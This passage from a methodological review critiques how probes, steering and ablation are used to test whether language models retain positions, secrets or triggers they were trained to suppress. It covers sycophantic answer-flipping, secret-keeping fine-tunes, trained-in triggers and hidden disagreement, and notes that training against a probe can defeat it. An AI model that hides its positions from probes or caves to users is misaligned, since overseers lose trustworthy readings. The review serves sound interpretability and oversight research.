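Regularisation penalises large weights, which hinders memorisation more than it hinders learning a pattern that many examples share. To fit random labels, a probe usually has to put large weights on small differences between activations, while a shared pattern needs only modest weights. Frank used λ = 1 throughout, but the probe still fitted shuffled labels perfectly, so this penalty was too weak to prevent memorisation. A fixed λ also restrains the probe less at layers where the activations are larger.

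Jalal-Kamali chose the penalty by nested cross-validation, which runs a second round of cross-validation within each fold's training data so that the test examples don't influence the choice. A control probe should use the same settings as the real one. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States* reuses the real probe's penalty in each fold, and *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) keeps the penalty and the number of dimensions fixed when refitting on shuffled labels.

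Other forms of regularisation had mixed results in Hewitt and Liang's experiments. Restricting the linear probe's weight matrix to rank 10 lowered accuracy by 0.2 points on the real task and 7.2 on the control task. Dropout, which randomly sets some inputs to zero during training, helped the linear probe but made the probe with two hidden layers slightly less selective. Stopping training early had little effect on word labelling.

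Too few examples can also hide a real signal. In *Before the Choice* (2026), probes on 5,376-dimensional activations scored 0.394 on a control signal with about 218 training cases, 0.621 with 421 and 0.752 with 852. If a probe performs at chance on the instruction-tuned model, a researcher should therefore check that the same number of examples is enough to find another property the model certainly encodes before concluding that training erased the position.

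Picking the best-scoring layer is another way to overfit. Guessing on 48 prompts gives 50% on average, with a standard deviation of about 7 points. Frank probed about 12 layers per model, and the best of 12 independent guessers would score about 62%. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real inflation is smaller, but not zero. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) shows this inflation in probes for the correctness of medical answers. When the probes were trained on shuffled labels, their AUC averaged 0.488 over all layers. At the best layer, it averaged about 0.56 across four models and four styles of writing, and reached 0.622. The real labels gave 0.71 to 0.77, so the probes do find a signal, but part of their lead over 0.5 comes from picking the layer.

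Frank picked each model's best layer using the same cross-validation scores that the paper reports, so those scores may be too high. As a check, Frank also averaged the scores over a preset band of layers, from 40% to 75% of the way through the model. For six of the eight models, the average was within 6 points of the best layer's score. For GLM-4 it was 78.8%, compared with 94.8% at the best layer, and for Phi-4-mini it was 83.3%, compared with 99.0%. The band average may be too low, since it may include layers where the information is weak, but the results for these two models still depend heavily on the choice of layer.

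Layer choice may also explain why the lowest score in Frank's results was higher on the held-out topic test (93.8%) than in ordinary cross-validation (73%). The held-out test should be harder, because in ordinary cross-validation the same topics occur in training and test data. But the ordinary scores probably don't come from each model's best layer. GLM-4 and Phi-4-mini, which had the smallest lead over shuffled labels in the ordinary test, are also the two models whose scores drop most away from their best layers.

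The solution is to choose the layer on separate data. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes 480 probes, one for each combination of six training datasets and 80 layers. The researchers used one dataset to pick the best of the 80 probes for each training dataset, then tested only those six further. With six topics, Frank could have chosen the layer by cross-validation on five and scored it on the sixth, repeating this with each topic held out in turn.

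Accuracy may also be the wrong criterion for choosing a layer. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but its selectivity was 26.0 on the first and 31.4 on the second. The first layer's slightly higher accuracy may only mean that word identity is easier to read there.

### What a small test set can establish

Frank describes the folds in the held-out topic test as containing 2 to 8 prompts. But the listed sizes add up to 24 prompts instead of 48, and some fold scores, such as 81% and 94%, are impossible with eight prompts or fewer. Doubling the listed sizes brings the total to 48 and makes those two scores 13 and 15 correct out of 16. If that is right, the number of errors can be calculated from the scores.

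| Model | Held-out topic score at the best layer | Errors out of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-9B, GLM-Z1-9B | 100% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Phi-4-mini | 99.0% | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.9% | 1 |
| GLM-4-9B | 94.8% | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 93.8% | 3 or 4 |

The score is the average over the six topics, so an error counts for more on a topic with fewer prompts. The scores for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B differ by a point, although the probe made one error on each.

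Frank infers from the GLM results that reasoning training sharpens the encoding, because GLM-Z1 had that training and GLM-4 did not. But the models differ by only four prompts. If they were equally good, four disagreements would all go the same way with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125, which is too high to rule out chance.

Perfect scores need confidence intervals too. Frank computed them by bootstrap, which draws new samples from the observed results, and the three perfect models got intervals of zero width. This is an artefact, because any sample drawn from 48 correct answers consists of correct answers. An exact 95% interval for n correct out of n has the lower limit

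0.025^(1/n)

which is the accuracy at which a perfect run would still happen 2.5% of the time. For 48 out of 48 this is 93%. For 8 out of 8 it is 63%, and for 4 out of 4, the likely number of prompts on Hong Kong, only 40%. Jalal-Kamali's intervals have the right form: for behaviours that never occurred in 100 responses, they run from 0 to 4%.

Even 93% is too optimistic a lower limit for the probe's accuracy on a new topic, because prompts on the same topic resemble each other and the probe tends to get them right or wrong together. If each topic counts as a single trial, six successes out of six give a lower limit of 54%. Frank argues that the perfect scores can't be an artefact of small samples, since other models scored lower on the same prompts. Those lower scores show that the test isn't trivially easy, but its results could still be imprecise.

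Another of Frank's experiments shows how misleading small samples can be. Frank measured how much more often each of 46 models censored questions about China than matching questions about the West. Going from eight to 32 prompts of each kind changed the difference from 88 percentage points to 9 for Moonshot's Kimi K2, and from −50 to +74 for Baidu's ERNIE.

### Leakage between folds

Cross-validation detects memorisation only if the test examples are really new. A random split can fail to ensure this, as with the members of Congress in Tam's data.

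In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, for example, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) study activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. To give the oracles something to find, they fine-tuned 20 copies of Qwen3-8B to keep a word secret, with four copies for each of five words (book, flag, leaf, moon and wave). The copies differed in whether they gave hints or refused to, and in how much ordinary conversation their training data included.

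Before testing the oracles, Bersia and Gaintseva used linear probes to check that the activations contained the secret. Each probe had about 2,100 examples, 100 from each copy and 100 from the original model, and classified each example by its secret word or as coming from the original. In five-fold cross-validation, accuracy was above 98% for every type of prompt and every layer, compared with 16.7% by chance, even when the models were answering questions such as "What is 15 times 27?"

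A random split puts about 80 of each copy's examples in the training data and 20 in the test data. Fine-tuning can leave small, consistent traces in a model's activations, so the probe could learn to identify each of the 20 copies and match it to its word. It would then score well on arithmetic prompts even if the word played no part in the model's computation. Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge this and treat the result as evidence of a trace that identifies the model and correlates with the word.

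A researcher could measure the problem with Hewitt and Liang's control task by assigning each copy a random word, refitting the probe and checking whether it predicts the assigned word on held-out examples. If it does, the 98% is no evidence that the probe detects the secret.

The remedy is the same as for authors, which is to keep each copy's examples together. In a partial version of this test, Bersia and Gaintseva trained probes on copies with one kind of fine-tuning and tested them on copies with another. They report that accuracy carried over in many of these combinations, which is better evidence that the probe detects something connected with the word. But they left out the unrelated prompts, where the result was most surprising. The copies for each word also shared training conversations, so the probe may detect traces of those conversations.

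Rewordings or translations of one question leak in the same way. If a base model opposes a policy in ten wordings of the same question, a random split lets the probe match a test wording to the training wordings and output the same label. All ten wordings belong in the same fold and count as one question when the researcher calculates the confidence interval.

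## Probing the same model before and after suppression

Measuring what suppression did to a position requires comparing the model before and after training, and probes can mislead in that comparison even if they don't overfit. A probe trained on the original model can miss a position that the suppressed model still represents, if training has changed how the model represents it. If a researcher instead retrains the probe on the suppressed model, it can succeed by using related information that both models always had.

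### When training rotates the direction

Suppose the activations for and against a policy form two round clouds of equal size, with centres three standard deviations apart along the probe's direction. The probe's AUC is 0.98. If training rotates the line between the centres by an angle θ and changes nothing else, the separation along the old probe's direction falls to 3 cos θ standard deviations. A rotation of 30° leaves 2.6 standard deviations and an AUC of 0.97. A rotation of 70° leaves 1.0 and an AUC of 0.77, and the probe falls to chance only at 90°.

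In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) fitted a probe for harmful requests on each of four base models and applied it unchanged to two successors: the developer's instruction-tuned version, and a version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on text written by its reasoning model R1. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one turned by 17° to 35°. The probes' AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on held-out types of prompt, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on a second set of 2,474 prompts.

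A rotation of this size doesn't show that training targeted the property either. In the DeepSeek versions, 38 control directions built from labels unrelated to safety rotated by similar amounts.

These results show that a direction can stay readable after a good deal of further training, which is encouraging for carried-over probes. But neither kind of successor was trained to stop distinguishing harmful requests, and suppression aimed at the property itself might damage the direction more. The probes also responded partly to how harmful a prompt sounded, since they flagged 29–42% of the alarming but harmless prompts in the second set.

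AUC can hide another kind of failure because it depends only on the order of the scores. If suppression moves every activation by the same large amount along the probe's direction, the probe classifies every text as "for". Its accuracy on a balanced test set drops to 50%, but its AUC does not change. Refitting only the constant b on a few labelled examples restores the accuracy, so a report of a failed carried-over probe should give both accuracy and AUC.

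If training rotates a direction, the old direction works less well for ablation than for probing. After a 30° rotation, the old probe still registers cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation, but ablating the old direction leaves sin 30°, or half of it, in the activations. This may be part of why ablating the base model's refusal direction had so little effect on instruction-tuned Llama, a result that Du and colleagues also report for a small Qwen model and for Gemma 2 9B. A refusal probe carried over from the base model might still work in those models.

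### What a retrained probe adds

A retrained probe can use anything that predicts the labels. If the labels are the base model's answers, and those answers can be predicted from the wording of the question, the probe can succeed as long as the suppressed model encodes the wording. This is how the probe on a small Llama in the previous section could predict a much larger model's behaviour.

A retrained probe therefore needs the same control, with a reference model that never held the position. The table lists the conclusions each combination of results supports, assuming the probes have passed the topic and overfitting tests.

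| Result in the suppressed model | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Carried-over probe keeps its AUC | The information is still there, along much the same direction | Whether later layers use it |
| Carried-over probe keeps its AUC but loses accuracy | The activations have shifted as a whole | Whether later layers use it |
| Carried-over probe near chance, retrained probe well above the reference model | The information is there along a different direction | Whether training moved the old direction or built a new one |
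| Carried-over probe near chance, retrained probe level with the reference model | Nothing beyond what any reader of the question would encode | Information that a linear probe can't read |
| Both near chance, with enough examples to find another property | No linear trace | Information that a linear probe can't read |

The first row is the most informative about whether a position survives, because a carried-over probe is not trained on the suppressed model. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (Shrivastava and Holtzman, 2025) found that probes fitted on base models could sometimes read answers that the instruction-tuned versions refuse to give. Probe readings could also track the tuned models' choices in pairwise comparisons. However, transfer was poor for some kinds of question.

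### A trigger trained in and then trained out

An experiment on Llama-3-8B-Instruct included a measurement taken before the model had learned the behaviour, which studies of real positions usually lack. Each prompt gave made-up biographical details about a user, such as sex, employment, education and age, and asked for an explanation of some topic. The experimenter trained the model to use "surprise" or a related word in its explanation whenever the details satisfied a decision tree, a rule in which the answer about one detail determines which detail matters next. The experimenter chose a complicated rule because a probe is unlikely to reach high accuracy on it unless the model computes the rule.

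Half the prompts satisfied the rule, so guessing gives 50%. Each probe learned from 1,000 prompts and faced 500 new ones.

Before fine-tuning, a probe on the best layer detected whether the details satisfied the rule with 74% accuracy. The model had no reason to compute the rule, but single details correlate with it, and a separate probe identified one of them, the user's sex, perfectly. After fine-tuning on 100,000 examples, the model followed the rule on 98.6% of test prompts, and probe accuracy reached 100%, first at layer 13. The experimenter then fine-tuned the model only on ordinary explanations, whether or not the details satisfied the rule. The behaviour almost disappeared, but a probe could still detect whether the details satisfied the rule with about 90% accuracy. After a longer run of 10,000 examples, accuracy was about 85%.

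One way to express this is as the share of the first training's gain that remained:

(90 − 74) / (100 − 74) = 16/26 ≈ 62%

(85 − 74) / (100 − 74) = 11/26 ≈ 42%

These percentages are rough. With 500 test prompts, the 74% has a standard error of about 2 points. The first share would be 67% if the true baseline were 70%, and 55% if it were 78%. The best layer also changed between stages, from 24 before training to 16 and then 13.

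A bigger problem is that accuracy can't rise above 100%, however strongly the model encodes the rule. Suppose the probe's scores on each side follow bell curves of equal width. Then the centres are 1.3 standard deviations apart at 74% accuracy, 2.1 at 85%, 2.6 at 90%, and 6.2 at 99.9%, which would often produce a perfect score on 500 prompts. On this scale, only 26% of the gain remained at first, when accuracy was 90%, and 16% later, when it was 85%. Neither scale is the right one, because a probe at 90% could be detecting a weak encoding of the whole rule, or a perfect encoding of some branches and nothing of the others.

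The experimenter shared this doubt and called the experiment mostly uninformative and weakly designed. If accuracy had stayed at 100%, that would have been clear evidence that the computation survived, but it's hard to say what 90% means. Probes for individual details and branches gave messy results. Llama probably already used a user's age and sex in some way, so meaningless invented attributes would have given a cleaner baseline. The experimenter also cautioned that LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, may behave differently from full fine-tuning of a large model.

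It seems safe to draw the more modest conclusion that training the behaviour away left internal traces of it and did not return the model to its original state. But the model had learned the rule from one deliberate round of fine-tuning. A political position absorbed in pretraining is learned from far more text and tied to far more of what the model does, and this experiment cannot show whether that makes it more durable.

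### Behaviour changes first and representations later

The drop from 90% to 85% suggests that training length matters. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, studied this in a setting where they knew exactly what had been removed. They generated sequences from an artificial grammar in which one symbol expands into a pair of symbols, each of those expands into another pair, and after four levels there are 16 tokens. In the main experiment, each of the 24 symbols had six interchangeable expansions, which work like synonyms.

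Luo and colleagues pretrained a transformer with 12.6 million parameters on the full grammar. They then fine-tuned it on sequences that used only three of the six expansions for every symbol. The fine-tuning data left out the other three, but nothing penalised them.

The share of deleted expansions in the model's output fell quickly from half to almost zero, first at the bottom level and last at the top. To test whether the model still recognized these expansions, Luo and colleagues fitted a linear probe at each checkpoint to predict which symbol a stretch of tokens came from. They fitted it on sequences with only retained expansions and tested it on sequences in which the symbol to be predicted used a deleted expansion.

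This design avoids the main weakness of a retrained probe. The probe is fitted without deleted expansions, so it can't learn a new cue for them. It succeeds only if the model still represents a deleted expansion the same way as its retained synonyms. Accuracy stayed close to 100% (chance is about 4%) long after the model had stopped producing deleted expansions, and fell only after orders of magnitude more training.

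The model also kept using the information the probe detected, without expressing it. When deleted expansions appeared in the first half of a sequence, the model could still interpret them and predict a permitted last token almost as well as possible, but seeing them did not make it produce them in the second half. Its ability to use them declined at about the same time as the representations.

Luo and colleagues explain the two timescales by how the weights move. The optimiser, Adam, keeps each update to a weight at roughly the size of the learning rate η. If the updates all point the same way, a weight has moved by about ηt after t steps. If they point in random directions, it has moved by only about η√t. The time needed to move a distance D is therefore

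t ≈ D/η for a consistent push, and t ≈ (D/η)² for random drift.

When the learning rate is cut to a third, a consistent push needs three times as many steps to produce the same change, and random drift needs nine times as many. Across three learning rates, the number of steps it took for the behaviour to disappear scaled as expected for a consistent push, while the number it took for the representations to disappear scaled as expected for random drift.

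Two further tests support this explanation. When Luo and colleagues changed the loss so that it stopped pushing down tokens that were already very unlikely, the representations decayed on the same schedule, so continued suppression was not causing the decay. When they added a strong enough pull towards the pretrained weights, the probe's accuracy stayed near 100% throughout the run, while the behaviour disappeared as before.

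They also retrained the model on the full grammar from different checkpoints. At the upper three levels, it relearned deleted expansions faster than a fresh network could learn them, provided the representations had survived. But relearning began to slow while the probe still scored near 100%, because longer fine-tuning makes the deleted expansions less probable and retraining has to undo that. Relearning speed and probe accuracy therefore measure different things. The retraining results come from a single run.

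A similar separation between output and ability appeared in natural language. A 34-million-parameter model was pretrained on documents that mixed English and French sentences, then fine-tuned on English alone. It almost stopped writing French well before step 100, but its ability to distinguish coherent French from shuffled French began to fade only after about step 100. Retraining on both languages brought French back immediately if it started before that point, and much more slowly if it started later. Luo and colleagues saw the same separation only in some cases when they trained two code-writing versions of Qwen to prefer one formatting style.

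If this carries over to political neutrality, a probe may still work after post-training only because training stopped before erasing the representation. Probing only the two endpoints, as in the comparison of base and instruction-tuned Llama, can't show whether the representation is stable or slowly declining, but probing several checkpoints during post-training would.

The transfer calls for caution. Luo and colleagues studied fine-tuning that narrows the range of inputs a model receives, and they got different results when they introduced new rules instead. Training a model to give balanced answers also introduces something new. The study also left out reinforcement learning, which developers commonly use for this kind of training.

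### Why training on other things can remove a feature

The deleted expansions never occurred in the fine-tuning data, so nothing there rewarded or penalised the model for representing them. By contrast, contested subjects keep appearing in the prompts of a model trained to be neutral. The toy compression network in *Hidden, Not Deleted* is closer to this case, because the feature (B) that Samanta and colleagues trained it to stop reporting kept appearing in the input.

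In one version they froze the compression stage, so B's contribution to the compressed vector stayed the same and only the output stage could change. B's output then detected B barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.505. Restoring only the constant added to B's output raised the AUC to 0.815. The recovery was incomplete, since the restored output caught just 35.5% of the inputs that contained B at a false alarm rate of about 1%.

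A second attempt to recover B failed. The output stage sets negative values to zero, and Samanta and colleagues replaced that step with the absolute value. B's output grew, as it would in a successful recovery, but its AUC was 0.159, far below chance, because the output now responded to another feature, A, which the network stored on the same axis with the opposite sign. This error was detectable only on inputs without B.

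In another version, with a smoother output function, suppression shrank B's typical output from 0.136 to 0.007, but the output still ranked the inputs almost as well as before, with an AUC of 0.851. Judged by output size alone, B would have looked suppressed. Similarly, the probabilities of words that a language model doesn't output may still carry information about the suppressed position. Before fitting a probe, it's worth checking whether "agree" remains more likely than "disagree" on the questions that the base model agreed with.

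When the compression stage could also change, restoring the constant achieved nothing (AUC 0.501), and the linear probe fell to chance as the first section described. Samanta and colleagues traced the cause by starting from networks with B already silenced and training them further in three ways:

| Further training | Size of B's contribution (0.200 at the start) | Linear probe AUC (0.867 at the start) |
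|---|---|---|
| Only the other 15 outputs, with B in the input | 0.0025 | 0.508 |
| Only the other 15 outputs, with B always zero in the input | 0.2000 | 0.702 |
| Only B's own output, still under the penalty | 0.1756 | 0.882 |

The penalty on B did little damage to the representation. Almost all of the loss came from training the other outputs while B was present. Samanta and colleagues give a formula for this under simplifying assumptions. If v is B's contribution to the compressed vector, the average error on the other outputs is

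L(v) = L(0) + (σ²/n) vᵀHv

where σ² is the variance of B, n is the number of features, and H measures how strongly the other outputs react to each direction. The added term can't be negative. As long as the other outputs react to B at all, the network reduces its error by shrinking v.

The derivation assumes that B is independent of the other features, so that it only interferes with them. If B is correlated with them, part of its contribution helps to predict them, and training can favour keeping it. Political position is probably correlated with other features in this way, since a model does better at continuing a speech or summarising an editorial if it represents which side the text is on. If so, neutrality training would leave the representation of other people's positions largely intact. It is much less clear whether it would also leave anything that marks a position as the model's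 own. Samanta and colleagues make no claim about language models, and this extension goes beyond what they tested.

### Directions that training builds

In the cases so far, the information existed before suppression, and the question was whether it survived. A researcher who starts from the suppressed model has to ask instead whether training created the direction that the probe finds.

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, examined this in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from five families. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with one of seven kinds of misleading cue. In the kind closest to sycophancy, the user says they believe a certain wrong answer. The other six include an irrelevant argument, worked examples with wrong labels, and a fake earlier reply from the model.

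They kept only questions that the model answered correctly without the cue. A case counted as "flipped" if the model switched to the suggested answer and "resisted" if it stayed with the correct one. For each bias, they used the difference between the two groups' mean activations as a direction. This direction separated flipped from resisted cases on held-out question sets with an average AUC of 0.69 to 0.82, depending on the model. Subtracting it restored the correct answer in 7–20% of flipped cases, while subtracting a random direction did so in under 5%.

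The base models hardly ever flipped. The base Llama 3.1 8B flipped in 11 cases, compared with about 5,950 for the instruction-tuned version. This left too few examples to find a direction in the base models, so Gupta and colleagues used the instruction-tuned model's flips as labels. They ran the same prompts through the base model and tested whether its activations could predict which questions the instruction-tuned model would flip on. Because some questions are harder than others, they repeated the test on prompts without the cue and subtracted the resulting AUC. In four of the families, the remaining gap in AUC was only 0.01 to 0.09. The directions from the base and tuned models were also nearly perpendicular, with cosines of 0.04 to 0.10.

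Gupta and colleagues conclude that post-training largely shapes these directions and amplifies the signal three- to fivefold. The first claim is well supported, but the three- to fivefold figure compares results with different baselines. For the base models they subtract the AUC on prompts without the cue, and for the tuned models they subtract the AUC of a random direction. Plain AUCs, averaged over the four families, show that the share of the signal already present in the base models depends on the bias. For the user's stated belief, AUC was 0.70 in the base models and 0.83 in the tuned ones, so more than half of the tuned models' lead over chance was already there. For five of the other biases, AUC averaged 0.54 in the base models and 0.73 in the tuned ones, so very little of the lead was there before post-training.

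The borrowed labels are also an odd test of the base model, because they record whether a different model, after further training, gave in to the cue. The base model could represent that the user believes C without containing anything that predicts how the other model reacts to that belief.

The fifth family was an exception, because base Qwen 2.5 7B flipped more often than its instruction-tuned version (about 5,580 cases against 3,680). Qwen's developers had used earlier instruction-tuned models to filter the base model's pretraining data and write some of it, which may be the reason, although Gupta and colleagues couldn't test this. Either way, a base model may already have post-training habits, so a carried-over probe fitted on one may not start from the unsuppressed position.

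OLMo 2's developers release intermediate versions, so researchers can see when the change happens. After supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training, the flip rate rose from 5.3% to 57.7%, and the directions already had a cosine similarity of 0.83 with the final ones. All of these measurements used single-letter answers given without reasoning. In a pilot with reasoning, the direction was much weaker and mostly unrelated to the one found without it.

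Fine-tuning can also raise a probe's score without strengthening the property the probe is meant to detect. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes probes that separated honest from dishonest conditions in five models. Their best AUCs ranged from 0.725 to 0.838 before the fine-tuning and rose by 0.162 to 0.275 afterwards. The paper cautions that the increase may come from traces of the fine-tuning. In four of the models, the probes carried over to a second set of questions with AUCs above 0.99, but such traces could carry over to those questions too.

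A researcher who finds a direction for "disagrees but doesn't say so" in an instruction-tuned model should look for it in the base model before describing it as a position that survived training. If the base model lacks it, the direction may still be real and affect the tuned model's answers, but it would be a product of post-training.

### The missing test on disagreement

The most direct experiment would be to train a model to stop stating a disagreement with its developer or user, and then probe for that disagreement. A search of research papers found no study from 2025 or 2026 that does this, although a developer may have reported one in a system card, the document that accompanies a model's release.

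In the closest study, *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) instructed models not to mention certain concepts, rather than training them not to. Probes could still recover the concepts from the activations, and the concepts still affected attention and the text that followed, even when the models avoided the words. But the instructions put the concepts in the prompt, so the models had to represent them to comply. Training adds nothing to the prompt, so the result may not carry over.

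The flipped cases in the sycophancy study also come close to a before-and-after comparison. In these cases, the model answers correctly until the user suggests a wrong answer, and then it gives that answer. But Gupta and colleagues probed for whether the model would give in, not whether its activations still favoured the right answer while it gave the wrong one.

A direct test could combine the better parts of these designs. The researcher records a model's answers to many propositions that users assert, in a crossed design, then fine-tunes one copy of the model to stop voicing disagreement and gives a second copy the same amount of fine-tuning on unrelated text. The researcher excludes some topics from both the fine-tuning and the probe fitting. If a probe fitted to the original model loses accuracy in the first copy but not in the second, the likely cause is suppression rather than further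 training in general. If it stays accurate in both, there is little need to retrain it. Testing the probe at checkpoints during fine-tuning would show whether its reading is stable or slowly fading.

The test would also need propositions that the model learned to accept because it was given good evidence. A probe that reads the model's answer, and not only the proposition, should register this change in what the model accepts. The fine-tuning also must not use the probe, since training against a probe can make it unreliable.

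## Steering and ablation: uncovering a position or injecting one

A probe can show that a model's activations still encode a position it was trained not to state, but not whether that information affects what the model writes. Steering and ablation can test this. If steering along a direction changes the model's answers, later layers respond to that direction. It is harder to show that the new answers express a position the model had kept, because strong enough steering can make a model state a position it never held.

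### Choosing a direction, a layer and a strength

Most researchers steer along a difference of means. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested such directions in Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 datasets about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Different wordings of the training prompts produced different directions that steered about equally well. Steering was more reliable when individual example pairs gave similar directions, and when the positive and negative examples were well separated along the steering direction.

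Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found no such link across 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, with a correlation of −0.05 between separation and steering success. The two results may be compatible, because Bas and Novak measured only the distance between the group means, while Braun also took the spread of each group into account. Two groups whose means are 4 units apart are well separated if each has a standard deviation of 1, but barely separated if it is 8.

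Finding the direction also takes enough examples. Frank compared each model's direction for politically sensitive questions with its direction for harmful requests. In Yi-1.5-9B, the two had a cosine similarity of 0.83 when the harmful-request direction came from eight pairs of prompts, and 0.06 when it came from 120. Frank recommends at least 60 to 90 pairs. A direction from one model is also unlikely to work in another. The political directions of Qwen3-8B and GLM-4 had a cosine similarity of 0.004, and using Qwen's direction on GLM-4 changed its refusals from 5 in 48 to 4 in 48.

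Steering usually works best in the middle layers, and Tam chose layer 18. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) first measured where steering had a reliable effect in each of three models. They then chose a layer near the centre of that range, which was 46–47% of the way through the model in each case. Trying many layers and reporting the best one inflates the result, as it does with probes.

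The same steering strength can have a large effect in one layer or model and a small effect in another, because activations differ in size. Ong and colleagues therefore scale the strength to the layer. As Bas and Novak increased the strength, the steered trait became more visible, peaked, and then declined, while coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero at the strongest settings. Across all their trials, steered answers averaged 49 out of 100 for coherence, compared with about 88 when a prompt asked for the trait.

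A researcher who tests a single steering strength may see no effect because the steering was too weak, or because it was strong enough to turn the answer into nonsense. Ong and colleagues avoid this by finding the range of strengths in which the text stays coherent, sampling answers at five strengths within it, and fitting a line to the scores. The slope summarises the response without depending on one hand-picked strength.

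### Restoring a position or supplying one

Steering can easily produce behaviour that a model was not holding back. In *Steering the CensorShip*, Cyberey and Evans (2025) built a direction from the difference between requests that a model refuses and requests it complies with. They used it to steer eight chat models towards refusal on harmless instructions, and the average probability of refusal rose from 0.01–0.03 to 0.47–1.00. In one example, a model that had written a haiku on request declined to write one when steered, on the grounds that it could not promote "violence, hate, or discrimination". Steering caused this refusal and the model made up a reason for it, so the refusal is not evidence that the model had been hiding an objection to haiku.

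The same can happen with political positions. Tam's two steering interventions produced opposite answers about Medicare for All, so at most one of those answers can be a position the model had retained. Steering towards claims of consciousness raises the same doubt, as a later section discusses.

A for/against direction already contains the answer, because it comes from examples that the researcher labelled and the sign of α picks the side. Cyberey and Evans's method is an especially clear case. It subtracts the activation's component along the direction, then sets that component to a chosen value, the same for every prompt. This removes anything the model had encoded along the direction, so the steered answer can't express it.

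A steering direction can't hold many facts. Cyberey and Evans also steered a small DeepSeek model that had refused to say what happened in China on 4 June 1989. Under steering, the model described protests by students and workers, the government's use of force, and deaths. The direction came from prompts on many subjects, sorted by whether the model skipped its reasoning, so it could not have contained the details of one event. Those details must have come from the model's weights, along with the mistaken claim that the protests began on that day. But a position for or against a policy has only two values, and a direction can easily supply one of them.

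This suggests that a better experiment for positions would steer the model's willingness to take a side, not which side it takes. The researcher fits a direction to the difference between answers that take a position and answers that stay neutral, with equal numbers of positions on each side. Steering along this direction should then give the model no information about which side to take. Suppose the base model supported 20 of 40 policies and opposed the other 20, and the steered model takes the base model's side on 33 of the 40. The chance of matching at least 33 by guessing is less than 1 in 40,000. Like a retrained probe, the experiment needs a comparison with a model that never held these positions.

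### Controls against injection

The most common control is to steer along a random direction of the same length. When Ong and colleagues did this with three models, scores for the models' behaviour moved by about 0.007 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 0.20 to 0.25 for a typical significant side effect of a real steering direction. This shows that a disturbance of the same length doesn't produce such side effects by itself.

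However, a random direction is a weak control. In 4,096 dimensions, its cosine with any given direction is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so less than 2% of a random push is along the position's direction. Steering along a random direction would not change the answers, whether the real direction restores a position or injects one. Directions that have a meaning are a harder test, and Frank used sentiment and formality as well as random directions.

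Steering towards the opposite position is more informative. If steering makes a suppressed model state either position equally readily, it is probably supplying both. If the old position needs much weaker steering, the model may have retained something of it. But the difference could also arise because neutral answers start out closer to one side, and earlier work that Bas and Novak review found that models are often easier to steer one way than the other.

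The strongest control is a twin, a model with the same architecture and training that never acquired the position. Jang and colleagues' bird classifier, which "recovered" a class it had not seen in its final training, shows the need for this control. The twin should also go through the same suppression training, because training a model to be neutral may make it harder to push towards any position. For positions that come from pretraining, an exact twin would require pretraining a second model without them. It takes less compute to teach one copy of a model a position on an invented question, leave that position out of the other copy's training, and then train both to be neutral.

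If a twin is available, the researcher can compare the smallest steering strength that makes each model state the position. The numbers in this example are invented. One unit of strength is the distance between a model's mean activations for texts in favour of a policy and for texts against it. The researcher steers each model along its own direction, and each entry is the number of answers out of 100 that state the position.

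| Strength | Suppressed model, old position | Twin, old position | Suppressed model, opposite position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 55 | 9 | 8 |
| 1.5 | 78 | 24 | 22 |
| 2 | 85 | 57 | 54 |
| 3 (text breaking down) | 61 | 60 | 58 |

At strength 2, steering makes the suppressed model state the position in 85% of answers, but it also makes the twin, which never held the position, state it in 57%. A researcher who tested only the suppressed model would see just the first figure and report that steering had restored the position. The difference between the models is much clearer at strength 1, where the suppressed model states the position in 55 answers and the twin in 9. The standard error of that difference is about 6 points, so chance can't explain it.

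Drawing straight lines between the rows gives the strength at which half the answers state the position:

suppressed model: 0.5 + 0.5 × (50 − 14)/(55 − 14) ≈ 0.94

twin: 1.5 + 0.5 × (50 − 24)/(57 − 24) ≈ 1.89

The suppressed model needs about half the steering strength. The last column shows that the opposite position takes a strength of about 1.94, so this model is not simply easier to steer. In this example, it would be reasonable to conclude that the earlier training left something that makes the old position easier to bring out. This could be a position that the model still computes but doesn't state, or only a tendency in the later layers to produce familiar phrases.

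Equal thresholds would not prove that training erased the position. If the suppressed model learned to withhold this particular position, it might need steering at least as strong as the twin does, even though the position is still there.

### Ablating political sensitivity in censored models

Frank's censorship study also changed the activations. Frank ablated the difference of means between the politically sensitive questions and their controls in four models, and had people classify the answers. Frank concludes that in three of the four, ablation removed the censorship and produced accurate answers. The results for these models, pooled and converted from percentages into counts out of 32, are much less clear:

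| Human classification | No ablation | Political direction ablated | Safety direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 15 | 17 | 14 |
| Partly factual | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| Evasive | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Confabulated | 5 | 4 | 2 |

With the political direction ablated, accurate answers rose from 46.9% to 53.1%, a gain of two answers. The standard error of that difference is about 12 points, twice the difference. The change also wasn't specific to the political direction. Ablating the safety direction, which separates harmful from harmless requests, gave 25 accurate or partly factual answers, compared with 24 for the political direction and 20 without ablation.

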